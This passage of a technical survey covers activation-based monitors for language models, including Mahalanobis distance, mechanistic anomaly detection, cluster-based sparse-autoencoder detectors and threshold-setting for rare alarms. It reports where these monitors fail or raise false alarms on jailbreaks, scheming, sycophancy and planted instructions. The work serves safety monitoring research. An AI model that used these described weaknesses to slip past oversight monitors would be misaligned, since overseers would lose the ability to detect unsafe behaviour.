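| Classifier trained on 3,000 labelled activations | 0.614 | 0.618 |

Here a geometric signal clearly beat a classifier trained to detect the property itself. But that classifier was weak, and an answer counted as true only if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. Yin and colleagues also found that dimension drops sharply as an answer approaches its end, so an answer cut off by a length limit could have a high dimension because it is unfinished. The method estimated dimension from 500 neighbours, a quarter of each dataset's answers, so the estimate is not very local.

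Viswanathan and colleagues computed the dimension of whole prompts at every layer and trained a linear classifier on these values to separate malicious from harmless prompts. It was 90 to 95 per cent accurate, better than two widely used guard models. However, the classifier learned from labelled prompts, so this result doesn't test whether the method can detect unforeseen problems. A classifier that used the entropy of each layer's predictions did about as well, so uncertainty may account for much of the result.

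### Mahalanobis distance

To measure how unusual an activation is, we can compare it with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of activations from normal text:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

The formula divides the deviation in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction. For example, a deviation of 10 counts as 1 if the standard deviation is 10, but as 10 if the standard deviation is 1.

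Mahalanobis distance depends much more on how rare the features are than on how many there are. Suppose features are independent, at right angles and of strength 1, and each is active with probability $p$. The variance along a feature's direction is $p(1-p)$, so an active feature adds

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

to the squared distance. A feature that is active on a tenth of tokens adds 9, and one that is active on one token in 10,000 adds 9,999. A simple state with one very rare feature can therefore be farther from normal than a complex state with hundreds of common ones.

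Many detectors average a text's activations before computing the distance, which can completely hide an anomaly. *AP-OOD* (2026) illustrates this with normal and anomalous texts that have the same average. In one dimension, for instance, tokens at 1 and −1 average to 0, and so do tokens at 10 and −10.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether unusualness helps a detector that already looks for unsafe behaviour. They trained guard models, which are language models that classify whole conversations as safe or unsafe, and left seven kinds of failure out of the training data. These included jailbreaks, scheming and extreme sycophancy. They then added a weighted distance to the guard's score. The threshold let through 99 per cent of familiar harmless conversations. For guards based on Gemma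 2 9B, the results in per cent were:

| Monitor | Unforeseen failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| Guard and average surprisal | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| Same, with 20 Swahili conversations in the reference data | 44.8 | 7.6 |

The distance improved detection by six percentage points, but it also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language. Just twenty examples removed most of these false alarms, though someone has to notice the problem first. The improvement was also uneven. Detection of jailbreaks rose from 46.3 to 64.7 per cent, but detection of insecure code rose only from 0 to 1.8 per cent. Detection of sycophancy rose by just four points, probably because its activations resemble those of familiar conversations. As in the medicine example, the state is concerning but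 hardly unusual.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Researchers have also tried to detect when a model reaches its answer in an abnormal way. In mechanistic anomaly detection, a detector learns from trusted cases what normal internal processing looks like and flags departures from it, whatever their cause. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this on "quirky" versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (Johnston et al.). It trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt names someone like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names someone like Bob. EleutherAI trained the detectors only on easy questions of the Alice kind, then tested them on hard questions of both kinds, with new names.

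In an earlier version, every normal prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by recognising a name. The new version used 16 names on each side, which made detection harder in most of the tests on Mistral.

Results differed greatly between tasks. Averaged over all detectors, the AUROC on Llama was 0.93 for addition but 0.53 for judging sentiment and 0.49 for city populations, although the model had learned the faulty rule for both of the latter tasks. In the population test, the correct answer happened to be nearly always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so normal test cases were unusual too.

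Some detectors estimated how much each attention head affected the answer, which is closer to the idea of abnormal processing than activations alone. With the same scoring rule, these detectors scored 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.846 and 0.762 for detectors that used activations. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that such methods didn't consistently beat simpler ones. It also found that detectors worked better on whole batches of test data than on single cases, but stopping a single harmful action requires detecting it without waiting for a batch.

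EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that detection depended on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to the total variance. When the averages were close, the detectors mostly failed. The group concluded that a model can develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

### Comparing like with like

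All four signals can be high for reasons unrelated to complexity or danger:

- **Position.** Activations vary in more directions later in a text, and early tokens are easier to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text for this reason.
- **Token type.** A comma and a technical term may have very different feature counts in perfectly ordinary text.
- **Vector length.** Longer vectors tend to have larger squared errors and, with a global threshold, more active features.
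- **Dictionary gaps.** A simple sentence in a language that the autoencoder never saw can have a large error.

A fairer score compares each token with a group $g$ of ordinary tokens of the same type, at similar positions and in the same kind of text:

$$z(x) = \frac{s(x)-\bar{s}_g}{\sigma_g},$$

where $s$ is the signal, and $\bar{s}_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are its mean and standard deviation in the group. Suppose that tokens in general have 60 active features, with a standard deviation of 20. The invented figures below show how the comparison can reverse a ranking:

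| Token, at position 800 | Active features | Score against all tokens | Mean and deviation in its group | Score within its group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 80 | 1.0 | 40, 10 | 4.0 |
| Technical term | 110 | 2.5 | 95, 15 | 1.0 |

The technical term still has more active features, but the comma is the unusual one. If later tokens do represent more information, adjusting for position also removes some real complexity. The score then shows whether a token is unusually complex for its position, which is what an alarm has to detect, but it can't be used to compare the amount of information at different positions. Using relative reconstruction error avoids the most obvious effect of length. A gap in the dictionary is still a problem unless the comparison group contains the same kind of text.

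The groups can also come from the activations themselves. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, sorted safe examples into clusters with similar autoencoder features. One of their detectors assigns each new response to the nearest cluster $c$ and computes

$$s(x) = \|m\odot(f(x)-\mu_c)\|_1,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the cluster's centre and $m$ keeps only the features that are most often active in safe text. Another uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder adapted to the nearest cluster. Both read the last token of the response, so they compare similar responses but don't check every token.

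Averaged over five models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, the results on toxic text, harmful requests and adversarial attacks were:

| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught at 5 per cent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |
| Reconstruction error within the nearest cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Distance from the nearest cluster's centre | 0.904 | 47% |
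| Mahalanobis distance from all safe examples | 0.893 | 48% |

With comparison within clusters, reconstruction error caught more cases than Mahalanobis distance, but the trained probe did much better than either. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text absent from the safe examples, the cluster-distance score's AUROC ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, so harmless cases usually scored higher than unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores in each cluster with 1 per cent of the unsafe data and 1 per cent of the new harmless data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96. But this correction requires labelled unsafe examples, which the original method did not need.

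### A thousand false alarms per million tokens

Even a signal that rarely fires on ordinary tokens can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of ordinary tokens pass the threshold, and that a million tokens contain ten real cases. The monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms. If it also catches all ten real cases, they make up 10 of 1,010 alarms, or about 1 per cent. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

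$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\alpha},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens that are real cases, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $\alpha$ its false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

False alarms also accumulate within a response. If tokens were independent, 63 per cent of harmless 1,000-token responses would contain at least one token above the threshold that 0.1 per cent of harmless tokens exceed. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the alarms would probably cluster in fewer responses. The false-alarm rate per token is therefore not enough to calculate how often the monitor interrupts a user.

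A second check could make such alarms useful. If it rejected 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, about half of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated errors. But if the first check selects activations with many active features and the second is a linear probe, interference between the features makes the probe least reliable on the activations it has to check.

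### Thresholds from few harmless examples

To set a threshold for rare alarms, developers need many harmless examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a study from Alibaba Cloud, gives the minimum. Suppose we place the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. If a share $\alpha$ of harmless cases score above some level, the chance that none of the $m$ does is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this chance at or below $\delta$, we need

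$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 95 per cent confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent requires 29 cases, 5 per cent requires 59, and 0.1 per cent requires 2,995. The cases must be independent, so 3,000 tokens from three texts are not enough. More cases are needed if tokens are compared only with others of the same type, at the same position and in the same kind of text. Each text can supply one token for every combination of type and position, but covering ten kinds of text at the 0.1 per cent rate would still take about 30,000 texts.

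A monitor can have the minimum number of harmless cases and still not be useful. Gao tested whether activation probes could predict if an AI agent would follow an instruction planted in a document or other tool result it had just read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but at a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which at least one of ten attempts was unsafe. Two others, with thresholds set for 10 per cent, had false-alarm rates of 18.7 and 20.0 per cent, apparently because the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold. In a test on web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set a threshold for either rate, so the monitors had to abstain.

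AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which would raise too many alarms to be usable. In one of Gao's exploratory tests, a probe trained with a different objective had a lower AUROC (0.918 instead of 0.934), but at the threshold for 10 per cent false alarms it caught more cases (81 per cent instead of 78) and raised fewer false alarms. These probes had all learned to detect a specific property. The AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.9 for most anomaly scores are therefore weak evidence that they would work as alarms.

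### Adding complexity to a trained probe

Even if a complexity signal is a poor alarm on its own, it could improve a probe trained to detect the property of interest. The signal is computed from the activation, so it adds nothing that a probe with unlimited computing power couldn't work out itself. But a linear probe can't compute some quantities, such as the number of active features, and might do better if given them.

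None of these results establishes such a gain. Chen and colleagues compared anomaly scores with a probe, and Yin and colleagues compared local dimension with a classifier, but these comparisons don't show how well the two methods would work together. The experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closest because it combines two scores, but it added a measure of unusualness to a guard model, not a measure of complexity to a probe.

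A direct test would be to train a probe on some kinds of failure, hold out others, and then combine the probe with the feature count or reconstruction error, adjusted for token type and position. The combined monitor should catch more of the held-out failures than the probe alone at the same rate of false alarms per conversation. It should also beat a probe combined with Mahalanobis distance, since otherwise the improvement could come from detecting unusual states, whether or not they are complex.

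The feature count might be more useful for setting the probe's threshold than as evidence of danger. In the earlier model with unit-strength features and 4,096 dimensions, the noise on a probe's reading is about 0.07 with 20 other active features and 0.31 with 400. To keep false alarms at 0.1 per cent, the threshold would have to be about 0.22 with 20 other features and 0.97 with 400. A feature of strength 1 would almost always pass the lower threshold. Raising the threshold for complex states would control false alarms, but the probe would then detect such a feature only about 54 per cent of the time.
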